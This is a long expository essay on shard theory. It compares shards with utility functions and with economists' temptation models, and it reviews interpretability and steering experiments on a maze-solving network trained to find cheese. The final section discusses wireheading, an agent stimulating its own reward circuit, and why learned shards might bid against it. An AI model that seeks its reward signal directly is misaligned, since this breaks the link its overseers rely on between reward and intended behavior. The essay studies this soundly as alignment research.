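Turner has said that if the mind mostly consists of evolved modules, shards probably don't explain most human values. A commenter on his essay proposed looking for genes with isolated effects. If a gene changed only how its carriers think about seeking power, genes would seem to have precise control over that concept. If genes instead work through rewards and settings for learning, each should usually affect many values at once. Miller notes that each gene influences many traits, which is what Pope and Turner would expect. But single genes also have scattered effects on the body, so this is weak support for their view.

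It would be more informative to find a drive in someone who had never received the rewards that supposedly build it. Pope's point about children and death is a test of this kind, but a child who became frightened on first understanding death might just be working out what death would mean for everything else they want. Animals allow cleaner experiments, and one proposal is to raise rats whose sodium never runs low.

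A third test would be to switch off an inborn circuit after it has helped form a desire. Suppose a detector for cute faces helped to make a woman fond of babies. If the detector only supplied reward, her fondness should stay the same at first and fade only as time with babies stops being rewarding. If it also responds directly to her thoughts about babies, her fondness should drop at once. In the first case, her baby-shard is entirely learned, as the 2022 definition requires. In the second, an inherited circuit produces part of her fondness, and that circuit could count as part of the shard only under Turner's 2024 definition, which doesn't depend on a circuit's origin.

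If Tooby and Cosmides are right about most human drives, psychologists could in principle list them as anatomists list organs, and one list would cover nearly everyone. They would need a separate list of Pope and Turner's shards for each person, though many entries could be the same, because most people have tasted sugar and been comforted by a parent.

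## Whether shards differ from the terms of a utility function

Suppose a woman likes sweets, her friends and being healthy. One could describe these preferences as three shards or as three terms of a single utility function. Turner thinks the descriptions differ because a utility function scores outcomes, while a shard bids for the actions and plans that come up. He also thinks a utility function stays the same in all contexts, but the strength of a shard's bids varies.

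### Bids and grades

Turner's example is a candy-shard made of a few thousand small rules. One makes the person grab any candy in the center of their visual field. Another sets the goal of getting candy when their hunger is above 50, their sugar level is below 6 and candy seems obtainable. A third makes them salivate if they hear the word "candy" while fairly hungry. Someone could lose the third rule and still like candy. None of the rules can score an arbitrary future, such as one in which the person owns a candy factory. Turner thinks it makes no sense to talk of maximizing the person's candy value, because there may be no quantity to maximize.

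He thinks this matters for safety. If an agent searches every possible plan for the one that a grading function scores highest, it will tend to find terrible plans that the function overrates, even if there are only a few. But an agent that cares about diamonds has no reason to look for plans that would fool its own diamond-shard, since fooling itself produces no diamonds.

The contrast between shards and the terms of a utility function is less sharp than it sounds. Turner also sketched pseudocode for an agent that values diamonds. The agent samples five changes to its current plan, predicts what each would lead to, and adopts the first one that its diamond-shard scores as an improvement. This shard takes a predicted outcome and returns a number, as a utility function does. Much of the protection against terrible plans comes from the search, which covers a handful of nearby plans and lets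 the agent think about which ones are worth considering. An agent with a utility function could search in the same way.

Bids therefore differ clearly from grades only in simple shards, like the baby's grabbing reflex, whose bids don't depend on predicted outcomes. When a shard plans, its bid for a plan may be the same as its grade for the plan's predicted result.

### What independent activation adds

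Turner's 2024 definition requires motivational circuits that can activate independently. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, and a LessWrong commenter called cubefox questioned what this adds, since a utility function can have parts too. Someone who wants food and wants to see their parents might have the utility function

$$U(o) = U_{\text{food}}(o) + U_{\text{parents}}(o)$$

and an outcome can score high on either part regardless of the other.

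The terms can even seem to switch on and off. Suppose the person is choosing between soup and a sandwich, and neither affects when they will next see their parents. The second term then adds the same amount to both options, so it doesn't affect the choice. If the parents phone to invite them to dinner, the term starts to matter. An observer would see a want that influences decisions only in certain contexts, although the utility function never changed.

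Turner denies that the idealized agent AIXI has shards, because it applies its whole utility function to every decision. That is true of the equation that defines AIXI, which has no circuits. But an engineer who built a rough approximation could compute the food term and the parents term on separate chips, and a researcher could then silence one without affecting the other. That machine would seem to have shards under the 2024 definition.

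To find a difference in behavior, we need to change the context while keeping the available outcomes the same. A fixed utility function will still rank the outcomes as before, but a collection of shards might not.

### Kwa's reply

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, answered that contextually activated circuits differ from the terms of a utility function in three respects.

An agent made of shards can value different things in different states. A shopper at the supermarket entrance might want to go home without sweets, then want sweets once she is standing in front of them.

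Shards can also be shallow, meaning that they are directed at actions or their near effects instead of their final consequences. Suppose years of praise have given the shopper a shard for putting vegetables in her cart, but nothing in her kitchen activates a wish to cook them. Every week she buys spinach and then throws it away. If she cared only about what she ate and what she spent, she would stop buying it.

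Finally, shards save computation because the agent doesn't have to evaluate most of its values. If a person has 1,000 values and considers 50 plans, scoring every plan on every value takes 50,000 evaluations. Scoring the plans on only five active shards takes 250. This doesn't affect behavior as long as the other 995 values would have scored all the plans equally. If one of them would have changed the decision, the person makes a mistake, which an observer might take for a change in the person's values.

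Kwa objected to Turner's view that shards are a matter of implementation, pointing out that changing values and shallow values both show in behavior. He suggested looking for an agent whose preferences change in response to identifiable features, such as the presence of cheese, but which is otherwise fairly rational. It would put effort into things in proportion to their importance and would mostly avoid the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles on which many people's choices fit no utility function. That pattern would suggest shards, whereas an agent that is inconsistent in every way might just be bad at making decisions.

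Turner and Kwa would classify some networks differently. A network might have separate circuits for food and parents that always add up to one consistent utility function. It would have shards under Turner's definition but show neither of Kwa's behavioral signs. A network whose circuits are too entangled to separate could show both signs and have no shards in Turner's sense. Turner's definition is more useful for steering a network from inside, while Kwa's signs are more useful to someone who can only observe its behavior.

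### Paying to avoid the sweets

The shopper at the supermarket makes Kwa's point about changing values easy to test. Suppose she scores the two ways her trip could end as follows:

| | Goes home without sweets | Goes home with sweets |
|---|---|---|
| **At the entrance** | 5 | 0 |
| **In the sweets aisle** | 5 | 8 |

The short way to the checkout leads through the sweets aisle. The long way avoids it but wastes time, which lowers her score by 1. At the entrance, she predicts that she will buy sweets if she takes the short way, and she now gives that outcome a score of 0. The long way scores 5 − 1 = 4, so she takes it. She would accept any detour that lowered her score by less than 5.

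Now suppose she has a fixed utility function over purchases and walking time. If she prefers to have no sweets, she walks down the aisle, buys nothing and gets 5. If she prefers sweets, she walks down the aisle and buys some. She never takes the long way, whatever her utilities are. Let $u_n$ be her utility for going home without sweets, $u_s$ her utility for going home with them, and $c$ the cost of the detour. Then

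$$\max(u_n, u_s) \;\ge\; u_n \;>\; u_n - c$$

The short way leaves both outcomes open, and an extra option can't hurt someone who will choose by the same scale later.

It could hurt her if she didn't fully control what she did. Suppose her hand had a 30% chance of throwing sweets into the cart by accident, and she couldn't put them back. The short way would then be worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, so she would go round even with a fixed utility function. But this doesn't explain a shopper who compares three brands of chocolate before paying, because she is choosing deliberately.

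Having shards doesn't guarantee that she will take the detour, either. She has to predict that her wants will change. If she assumes that she will feel the same in the aisle as she does at the entrance, she will walk in and buy sweets.

### A utility function that fits anything

A defender of utility functions can let them grade more than purchases. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah gives a recipe that works for any agent whatsoever. Let $h$ be the history of everything that has happened so far and $a$ the agent's next action. Then define

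$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent would take action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent gets 1 at every step, and any other behavior gets less. A commenter pointed out that an agent might sacrifice a point now to collect more later, but giving it 0 forever after the first time it behaves differently prevents this. The shopper's function gives 1 for taking the long way at the entrance, and also 1 for buying sweets if she is ever in the aisle. A robot that only twitches also maximizes a function of this kind.

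Such a function can't be used to predict what an agent will do, because someone has to know what the agent would do in every situation before writing the function down. If the shopper makes 20 yes-or-no choices on one trip, she could face a choice after any of 1,048,575 sequences of earlier choices, and the function needs an entry for each.

Shah used this to argue that theorems about consistent choice can't show that an intelligent agent has goals. The same argument is a problem for shard theorists' claim that people aren't utility maximizers. That claim is false if utility can depend on whole histories, so it is meaningful only once someone specifies what utility can depend on.

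In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace replies to Shah that coherence depends on the preferences an agent actually has, not on whether its behavior fits some function. If the shopper really wants different things at the entrance and in the aisle, she is inconsistent even if some function fits her movements. This seems right, and it helps the shard theorist. But it requires a way to learn what an agent wants without relying only on its behavior, which for a trained network probably means examining its internals.

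### Temptation without changing preferences

A more serious rival comes from economics. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, consider someone who prefers a vegetarian lunch in the morning but will crave a hamburger at lunchtime, and who therefore picks a vegetarian restaurant. They don't assume that this person's preferences change. Instead, they give her one fixed ranking of menus, meaning the sets of options from which she could choose later. The value of a menu $A$ is

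$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[\,u(x) + v(x)\,] \;-\; \max_{y \in A} v(y)$$

Here $u(x)$ is how good option $x$ would be if it were the only one available, and $v(x)$ is how tempting it is. At lunchtime she takes the option with the highest sum $u + v$. If that isn't the most tempting option, self-control lowers her utility by the difference in $v$ between the most tempting option and the one she takes.

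Suppose that for the shopper, going home without sweets has a $u$ of 5 and a $v$ of 0, while going home with them has a $u$ of 0 and a $v$ of 8. In the aisle the sums are 5 and 8, so she buys sweets, and the short way is worth 8 − 8 = 0. The long way offers only the outcome without sweets, so it is worth 5 − 1 = 4 after subtracting 1 for the walk. She therefore takes the long way, as the shopper with changing values did.

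If the sweets had a $v$ of only 3, she would resist them, because 5 is more than 3. But resisting would subtract 3 from the value of the short way, leaving it worth 2, so she would still take the long way. This is a precise version of the objection to Pope's Oreo example, that someone might hide a cookie just to avoid an unpleasant struggle.

Gul and Pesendorfer note that when self-control is prohibitively difficult, their model implies the same behavior as an older theory by the economist Robert Strotz, in which a person's tastes change and the earlier self tries to outwit the later one. In a later paper, *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (2002), they add that in finite settings their model covers all the behavior that theories of inconsistent preferences produce. The shopper's detour therefore can't show that her values depend on context.

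The theories disagree about whether the detour is good for her. On Strotz's account, the detour helps the shopper at the entrance but hurts the shopper in the aisle, so nobody can say that she is better off overall. In the temptation model, she has only one set of preferences, and avoiding the sweets clearly satisfies them. Shard theory seems closer to Strotz on this point, since the detour prevents the outcome her sweets-shard favors.

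The temptation model also helps with a problem in the gated sum, where different pairs of shards can produce the same behavior. If someone has some self-control, and a smaller menu is sometimes but not always better for them, their choices among menus determine $u$ and $v$, apart from the units and zero points. The menus people avoid therefore give information about their values that their choices from a menu don't. But this information isn't enough to identify individual shards, because $v$ combines every temptation into a single scale.

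### Where the two accounts still differ

Gul and Pesendorfer assume that only the strongest temptation on a menu matters. Suppose a salad has a $u$ of 5 and a $v$ of 0, while chips and ice cream each have a $u$ of 0 and a $v$ of 3. A menu of salad and chips is worth 2, because the diner eats the salad, worth 5, and resisting the chips subtracts 3. The menu is still worth 2 if ice cream replaces the chips or is added to them.

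A snack-shard could behave differently. If each treat in view activates it a little more, the diner might resist the chips alone and the ice cream alone, but give in when both are there. She would then pay more to avoid a table with both than to avoid a table with only one of them. The 2001 paper mentions that temptation might accumulate like this, but excludes the possibility to keep its model close to standard theory.

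Finding such a diner wouldn't show that she has shards, because economists have extended the model. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue that the original assumption rules out plausible kinds of temptation, and propose a broader model of an agent who is otherwise rational in the standard sense. Others have modeled self-control as weakening when temptations are present.

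A better test would keep the menu fixed and change only the cue. Suppose the supermarket moves its sweets into a drawer at the checkout, and the shopper knows she can ask for them. Her menu is the same, so in the temptation model she should want them just as much. If her sweets-shard responds mainly to the sight of sweets, as research on cue-triggered wanting suggests, she will ask for them much less often than she used to pick them up.

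An economist could reply that visible sweets and hidden sweets are different options, each with its own $v$. This is reasonable for a single distinction. But if we also have to assign separate values to sweets at a party, sweets after an argument and sweets in a red wrapper, the utility function starts to resemble Shah's list of everything the agent would do.

Shard theorists can do better than this only if they can predict the numbers. They do predict that sweets should tempt the shopper most in situations like those in which she has enjoyed them before. The temptation model doesn't explain where $v$ comes from. A shard theorist could therefore treat shards and temptation utilities as compatible, accepting the model as a good description of the shopper and using her past rewards to explain why her $v$ is high for chocolate and low for licorice.

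### Utility as a tool that shards use

Some supporters of shard theory make a larger claim about utility functions. In *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, the LessWrong writer DragonGod defines a strongly coherent system as one that approximately maximizes the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world. This definition avoids Shah's problem because it excludes utility functions over whole histories. DragonGod argues that no animal is strongly coherent, that deep learning is unlikely to produce a system that is, and that much AI safety work has assumed such systems anyway. DragonGod calls the argument low-confidence speculation.

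The essay quotes Turner's view that "utility is a measuring stick which is pragmatically useful in certain situations". His example is an agent with a shard for dogs and a shard for diamonds. Suppose the agent pays two diamonds for a dog at the kennels, where the dog-shard is most active. The next day it sells the dog for one diamond at the mine, where the diamond-shard is most active. It now has one fewer diamond than it started with and the same number of dogs.

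Both shards would do better if the agent valued a dog at 1.5 diamonds wherever it was. It would then refuse to pay two diamonds for a dog or to sell one for a single diamond. An agent that made this change would have adopted a small utility function for trading, because its shards favor plans that lead to more dogs and more diamonds. Turner says this wouldn't commit the agent to using one utility function in all contexts, or to having preferences about the whole history of the universe.

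Turner has said that a wide range of minds made of shards would settle into maximizing expected utility. He regards this as a mild claim because the shards would choose the utility function, and would reject one if they foresaw and disliked its consequences, such as filling the universe with tiny dog-like patterns. The commenter he was answering replied that shards might not be very smart and could choose badly, and that competition might force them to choose before they were ready. DragonGod doubts that such minds would converge on a single function at all. He argues that becoming strongly coherent would destroy most of what a person now values, so a person who understood this would refuse a pill that made them coherent.

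The pill argument is persuasive when the change is sudden and total, but the agent with the dogs and diamonds got its exchange rate by fixing one wasteful habit. It could fix the next one the same way, and no single step would feel like taking the pill. Someone who often regrets what they did in the sweets aisle might welcome many such steps.

Evidence from existing minds doesn't settle how far the steps lead. In a 2023 survey by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, experts rated more intelligent entities as less coherent, with a single ant at the coherent end and humans at the other. But an ant may seem coherent only because its routine is simple. If it keeps following that routine after someone moves it away from the nest, it isn't maximizing anything about the nest.

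Which mistakes training removes depends largely on which ones reduce reward. Yudkowsky, replying to Shah, argues that training that grades results will remove behavior that goes in circles, whether or not some strange utility function would fit it. Training would remove the trades at the kennels and the mine if the agent made them often and they reduced its reward. If the agent visited only the kennels during training, nothing would have corrected the price it accepts at the mine.

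## The search for shards in a maze-solving network

The maze network's training mazes had cheese only near the top-right corner, so it provides a real example of behavior that training never corrected. In 2023, Mini and colleagues, supervised by Turner, used it in the first attempt to find shards inside a trained network.

Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 networks of the same design, each for 200 million time steps on 100,000 mazes. For the first network, the cheese was always in the top-right square. For the second, it was somewhere in the top-right two-by-two block, and so on up to 15 by 15. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the fifth. Its mazes were between 3 and 25 squares wide and had no loops, so exactly one direct route connected any two squares. The mouse always started at the bottom left.

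The first network ignores cheese outside the corner, which makes sense because its cheese never moved in training, so the mouse had no need to look for it. The second rarely moves toward such cheese, and the other 13 all go out of their way for it at least sometimes. With a five-by-five block, running to the corner is not quite enough, since the mouse still has to find the right square. Turner takes this as evidence against the view that training selects goals that maximize reward, because corner-seeking alone would have missed some of the cheese. But running to the corner and then looking around for cheese would have earned about as much reward in training as seeking cheese from the start.

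### When the mouse goes for the cheese

In many mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the mouse doesn't have to choose between them. Mini and colleagues therefore looked at mazes with a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. They ran the network on 10,000 random mazes, then discarded those that had no decision square or had cheese in the training block. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time.

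They tried to improve on this with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Of the eleven features they tried, six beat the constant guess by themselves. A regression on all six was right 84.1% of the time. One on just three of them was right 82.4% of the time, which removes nearly two-fifths of the wrong guesses:

| Distance | Accuracy using only this | Accuracy using only the other two |
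|---|---|---|
| **Cheese to top-right square, straight line** | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| **Cheese to decision square, in steps** | 75.4% | 81.9% |
| **Cheese to decision square, straight line** | 76.1% | 81.7% |

The mouse was less likely to get the cheese when any of these distances was greater. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. In one maze the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese on its way to the corner, but in another it didn't go two squares out of its way for cheese near its starting point. Pope and Turner would expect this, since reward strengthened cheese-seeking only near the corner.

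An earlier version of the analysis had a fourth feature, the distance from the decision square to the training block. The mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the block was farther away, which surprised the researchers because such situations are less like training. One reader found this natural, since a mouse far from the corner has a longer walk to the alternative. Another warned that a regression can give correlated features misleading weights, even with the wrong sign. Mini and colleagues then repeated the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data. Only the weights of the three features in the table kept the same sign throughout. They dropped the fourth feature, which by itself predicted slightly worse than the constant guess.

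The number of steps from the decision square to the cheese and the straight-line distance between them have a correlation of 0.886, so it is hard to tell whether both affect the mouse's choice. The number of steps almost certainly does. When the researchers edited mazes by hand to lengthen the route to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the mouse became far less likely to turn toward the cheese. They checked which way it turned as well as whether it reached the cheese, so the extra chances to go astray on a longer route can't fully explain the effect.

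The straight-line distance is more interesting for shard theory. Discounting depends on the number of steps to the cheese, so the straight-line distance would not affect a mouse that only weighed discounted cheese against a discounted corner. But the evidence for this effect is weaker. In a second batch of 10,000 mazes, leaving the straight-line distance out made no difference to the accuracy of some regressions. Across the 13 networks that pursue cheese, the weight on straight-line distance was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one, while the other two features had negative weights in all 13.

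The researchers also sketched a fixed utility function that might explain the two stronger effects. It would give the mouse some value at every step for being close to the corner, and extra value for being on the cheese's square. Cheese near the corner would then be worth more, because the mouse could get both values at once. The researchers doubted that such a function would predict the mouse's behavior in detail, but they hadn't tested one. So the case against a simple utility function depends heavily on the least certain of the three effects.

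### Channels that track the cheese

To find out how the network represents the cheese, the researchers moved the cheese around a maze and watched the activations halfway through the network. The activations there form 128 grids, which they call channels, and in 11 of them the pattern visibly moved with the cheese. Channel 55, for example, has values of around 0.6 where the cheese is and mostly negative values elsewhere.

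A channel could follow the cheese without affecting what the mouse does, or it could also carry other information. Mini and colleagues tested this by running the network on one maze while replacing the 11 channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels affect the mouse's behavior only by encoding the cheese's location, a swap should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, even if all the walls are different.

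Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' activations with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely move at the decision square 40% of the time. When the other maze had the cheese in the same place, the move changed 11% of the time. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's location, but they must also carry something else, or the second figure would be close to zero.

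A second measure gave a weaker result. The researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes. For the cheese channels, the average change was 1.26% when they chose the other maze without regard to where its cheese was, and 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Only the cheese channels showed the expected difference, but Turner had hoped for a larger one. The average may hide the effect, since it combines a big change at one fork with small changes at dozens of corridor squares where the mouse has nothing to decide.

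### Moving the target with one number

If channel 55 helps direct the mouse to the cheese, changing it should send the mouse somewhere else. The researchers set a single activation in the channel to +5.5, about nine times its usual value at the cheese, and left the other 32,767 activations at that layer alone. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to the edited activation.

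They measured success by what they call the normalized path probability. If the direct route to a square takes $t$ steps, and the network gives the correct move at step $i$ a probability of $p_i$, then

$$P_{\text{path}} = (p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_t)^{1/t}$$

This is a kind of average probability of making the right move. In mazes 13 squares wide, with the cheese removed, its mean over all possible targets was 0.647 when the researchers edited only channel 55, and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, setting one number in each to +1.

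Control over the mouse is looser than these scores suggest. A mouse that makes each move correctly with probability 0.647 has only a 1.3% chance of walking ten steps without a mistake, and at 0.695 the chance is 2.6%. It can turn back after a wrong move, so it will reach the target more often than that. Control also depends on where the target is. With an edit to seven of the channels, the average score was about 0.9 for targets on the route from the start to the top-right corner, and below 0.3 for targets 25 steps off that route. When asked about the far corners of large mazes, Turner guessed that the edit would work about half the time for the top left and 14% of the time for the bottom right.

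Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. The network must therefore have ways of tracking cheese besides these 11 channels, and a complete cheese-shard would have to include them.

### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The researchers also made two steering vectors. One, the cheese vector, is the network's activations with cheese in the maze minus its activations without cheese, both computed with the mouse at its starting square. They subtracted this vector from the activations at every step. At the starting square, this recreates the activations for a maze without cheese. At other squares, it might not have a sensible effect, because the network's activations change as the mouse moves.

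Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning toward the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the mouse mostly went toward the corner instead. Random numbers of a similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent, so the result didn't come merely from disrupting the network.

Adding the vector had almost no effect on the mouse. The researchers had first thought that subtracting it might remove a general motivation to seek cheese, but then adding it should have made the mouse keener. The vector also worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. In many mazes, subtracting it made the mouse behave just as it would if there were no cheese. Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, suggested that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one location. This would explain all of these results, including why adding the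 vector did so little, since a mouse that can already see the cheese doesn't benefit from seeing it more clearly. The explanation is incomplete, because in a few mazes the mouse behaved differently from one in a maze without cheese.

Turner based the top-right vector on Grietzer's observation that the mouse is more attracted to the corner when it can get all the way there. He opened a corridor to the extreme top right of a maze and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding the result made the mouse head for the corner in a range of mazes, including some where it had stopped in a dead end lower down. The vector often worked in mazes other than the one it came from, although a vector from a small maze sent the mouse to the middle of a larger maze. At 20 times its normal strength, the vector made the mouse move down and left. Subtracting the vector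 did not make the mouse avoid the corner, and Turner did not know why.

The two vectors also worked when applied together. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector made the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner.

Turner later relied on these results when he counted the maze network as having shards under his 2024 definition. But the network doesn't have a single direction for cheese, unlike the hungry person in his example, who has a single vector for wanting food. If each cheese vector works for a five-by-five area, a 25-by-25 board needs at least 25 of them.

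### How near the cheese must be

In 2024, a participant in a course on AI alignment used the same network to measure how far the influence of cheese extends. The experiments used mazes 15 squares wide with no internal walls. Cheese strongly affected the mouse's movements in nearby squares but had little effect farther away.

Information about the cheese was still getting through, so its loss doesn't explain this. The participant trained simple classifiers to detect from a layer's activations whether there was cheese in the maze. They were almost perfect at most layers, wherever the mouse was, and still 90% accurate at the final one. At the layer that contains channel 55, a single activation was enough to detect the cheese.

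The participant then put cheese in the bottom-left corner, moved the mouse away from it along the diagonal, and measured how much the cheese changed the activations at each layer. In the early layers, the change was about the same at every distance. In the later layers, it was largest when the mouse was next to the cheese and had mostly faded by about four diagonal squares, or eight steps, since the mouse can't move diagonally.

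The pattern looks like a gate, because the network represents the cheese wherever the mouse is, but the cheese affects the choice of move only when the mouse is close to it. Discounting alone doesn't seem to explain this. If cheese is worth 10 and each step of delay takes off 10%, it is worth 4.3 from eight steps away and 1.2 from twenty. A mouse that always maximized this value would still walk twenty steps for 1.2 if it had no better option. The mouse seems to have had no better option in the middle of an empty maze, because without cheese it showed no clear preference for the corner or any other direction.

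This is some evidence for shards rather than a simple utility function. It also suggests that the apparent goal of reaching the corner may partly be a tendency to follow edges. However, empty mazes are very unlike the training mazes, and a network's behavior in them may reveal little about its behavior elsewhere. The activation measurements also can't separate straight-line distance from the number of steps, because the mouse moved only along the diagonal.

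### How the predictions fared

Shortly before the results appeared, TurnTrout (Turner's online name) asked readers to forecast them in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. His team had recorded its own forecasts during the project and promised to publish them later. Several appear in the accounts of the experiments.

The results supported the broadest prediction, that the network would pursue different goals in different contexts. The team had expected only two goals, the cheese and the corner, and at first dismissed mazes where the mouse went to neither as exceptions. They later concluded that the mouse had a richer set of goals. Before the project began, Turner proposed a behavioral experiment to test whether straight-line distance matters after accounting for the number of steps. The first analysis found that it does, but later checks made this less certain.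 The team also expected the mouse to choose cheese more often at decision squares near the corner, but the data did not support this.

Turner's forecasts about steering were too cautious. He gave his first idea for a top-right vector a 30% chance of working, and it worked. He thought it 80% likely that the cheese vector would work in at least 7 of the other 14 networks. It worked in all those that clearly pursue cheese, though less cleanly in some than in others. These successes are stronger evidence about how easily such networks can be steered than about shard theory. Adding the cheese vector or subtracting the top-right vector did nothing, which shard theory had not predicted.

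The results were not obvious, judging by the readers' answers to TurnTrout. One reader gave an 80% chance that the network would plan for a single objective, and another gave 0.5%. Five readers gave chances between 1% and 40% that editing at most one activation in 10,000 could redirect the mouse in most mazes. But one reader, who had talked to the team but tried to answer as if he hadn't, expected the mouse to go right in general and turn to the cheese when it was close. He also expected straight-line distance to matter more than distance through the maze. He based this on what this type of network learns easily, since each layer mostly combines information from neighboring parts of the picture. A network could therefore respond to visual closeness because of its design, whether or not it has shards.

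Another critic doubted that the results would hold for stronger agents. He offered to bet at even odds that DreamerV3, a learning algorithm that trains a world model as well as a policy, would produce a mouse that reached the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes. Turner said this would somewhat surprise him, and he didn't think the original network was too weak for its task, because a network with a quarter as many channels per layer had also learned to get the cheese every time in training.

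### A belief or a motive

Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the network's motivation to seek cheese. The most important objection came from a reader of their online account, who asked why they didn't say instead that the channel carries the network's belief about where the cheese is. Telling a toddler that her juice is in the bedroom makes her go there, but it doesn't change how much she wants juice.

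Grietzer replied that the channels are not interchangeable. Channels 42 and 88, for example, both track the cheese, but each seems to start a computation that encourages the mouse to pursue it under slightly different conditions. Changing channel 42 affects the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. He therefore saw each channel as a perceptual gate to its own cheese-seeking computation.

Turner replied that he used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean whatever part of the network's computation draws the mouse to a target that follows the cheese. That definition includes channel 55. He added that any motivation must eventually reduce to parts that don't look motivational, so it is not surprising if one part, examined closely, only records where the cheese is.

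The reader agreed with the last point but argued that changing the beliefs of an agent that makes complicated plans won't reliably produce a chosen kind of behavior, such as petting every cat it meets, whereas changing its values might. Turner accepted this and said he was more interested in how learned motivations are structured than in using such edits to control advanced systems.

Grietzer's reply is reasonable, but several computations can also use the same belief in different ways. Most of the evidence supports the reader's objection. Editing channel 55 moves the mouse's target, as false information about the cheese would. The mouse sometimes ignores the edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. Subtracting the cheese vector has mostly the same effect as hiding the cheese, and adding it doesn't make the mouse want cheese more. Turner's definition avoids the objection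 by counting the toddler's belief about the bedroom as part of her juice-shard. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier view that shards use a shared world model, since a shard for tidying up could use the same belief.

The two readings are hard to separate because this network's maze contains only one object worth seeking, unlike the maze of the key-and-gem network that researchers studied later. In nearly all of the training, a signal meaning "the cheese is here" would have led to the same moves as one meaning "go here". An experiment could distinguish them by training a copy of the network further, with a penalty for touching the cheese and a reward for reaching the corner. If channel 55 still marks the cheese afterward, and setting one of its numbers to +5.5 now drives the mouse away from the matching spot in the maze, the channel carries a location that the network can use either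 to approach or to avoid the cheese. If the channel stops responding to cheese and begins to mark the corner, it is closer to a motive.

A quicker check, without retraining, is to look at the network's second output, which the training algorithm used to forecast the return. If channel 55 carries a belief about where the cheese is, setting it to show cheese next to the mouse should raise the forecast as well as change the mouse's move. If only the move changes, the channel is more like a command to go to that location.

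If the channel is a belief, the motive must lie later in the network. Another reader proposed looking for it by subtracting the cheese vector at each layer in turn. At the input, this erases the cheese from the picture, and the reader reasoned that the network must have begun to plan its moves at the layer where the subtraction stops working. The researchers had already tried every layer, but only to choose the one that looked most interesting. To show they had found a motive, they would need an edit that makes the mouse lose interest in cheese anywhere in the maze, while a classifier can still read the cheese's location from later activations.

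## What a shard is about: concepts in the learned world model

Pope and Turner say that a juice-shard steers toward juice as the baby represents it, not toward the taste of sugar or the reward that follows. Lang noted in a comment under *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* that LawrenceC's account stresses this more than his own. If Pope and Turner are right, nobody can say what a shard steers toward without knowing which concepts the agent has.

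### How juice becomes the target

According to the argument, the baby learns a pattern of brain activity that occurs whenever juice is around, whether she sees a pouch or hears someone pouring, because it helps her predict what comes next. She would learn it even if juice never brought reward. When a decision leads to a sip, reward strengthens the computations behind it. Those computations used her concept of juice, and they can't have used a concept of reward, because she has none. So the thought of juice, rather than the thought of reward, comes to motivate her.

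Millidge makes the same division in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), which he warns is almost certainly wrong in many respects. He suggests that people learn the concepts behind their values without reinforcement, mostly through language, and that reward signals then help tie those concepts to behavior.

The gated sum's training rule gives a way to check the second step. Suppose the bid for a plan $p$ is a weighted sum of the concepts in its predicted outcome,

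$$b(p) = \sum_k \theta_k\, c_k(p)$$

where $c_k(p)$ is 1 if the outcome involves concept $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. When plan $p$ leads to reward, the push on the weight $\theta_k$ is

$$c_k(p) - \sum_q P(q)\, c_k(q)$$

As with a gate, the push on a concept's weight is the concept's presence in the chosen plan minus its average presence across the possible plans. Suppose the baby is equally likely to drink juice or play with blocks, and she drinks the juice. The weight on juice gets a push of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A concept she lacks is absent from both plans, so its weight gets no push, as Pope and Turner's argument requires.

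But if the child also predicts that juice will taste sweet and feel good, the weights on sweetness and pleasure also increase by 0.5. The rule gives credit to every concept that distinguishes the rewarded plan from the alternatives. Pope and Turner concede that shards for pleasure can form, and on this model they seem hard to avoid once a child can predict her own pleasure.

The order of learning therefore matters. If the baby already chooses juice 95% of the time when she first forms a concept of pleasure, the next sip gives that concept a push of only 0.05. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". In the 1960s, Leon Kamin found that rats that had learned to expect a shock after a noise learned little about a light he later added to the noise.

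New experiences weaken this protection. Suppose a child who can predict pleasure meets three new, good-smelling foods in turn and eats each one instead of doing something neutral. All the weights start at 0, and each reward changes them by exactly the push. After three meals, the weights on the foods are 0.50, 0.38 and 0.29, while the weight on pleasure is 1.17, because it gained from all three. The next food that smells good gets a bid of 1.17 before she has tasted it. Varied experience tends to reinforce whatever the rewards have in common, if the agent represents it.

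Wanting pleasure is not the same as wanting reward, since a child can notice that something feels good without knowing that she has a reward circuit.

### Stimulating one's own reward circuit

Wireheading means stimulating one's own reward circuit directly, as though through a wire into the brain. Pope and Turner argue that a juice-shard would bid against it, because a toddler who understood wireheading would predict a lot of reward but no juice, and the shard responds to juice. They give the same explanation for why most adults who hear of wireheading don't want it. An online essay, *towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization*, argues that the explanation needs no algorithm special to humans, since whatever determines whether people wirehead also determines whether artificial agents do. A reply defending shard theory agreed.

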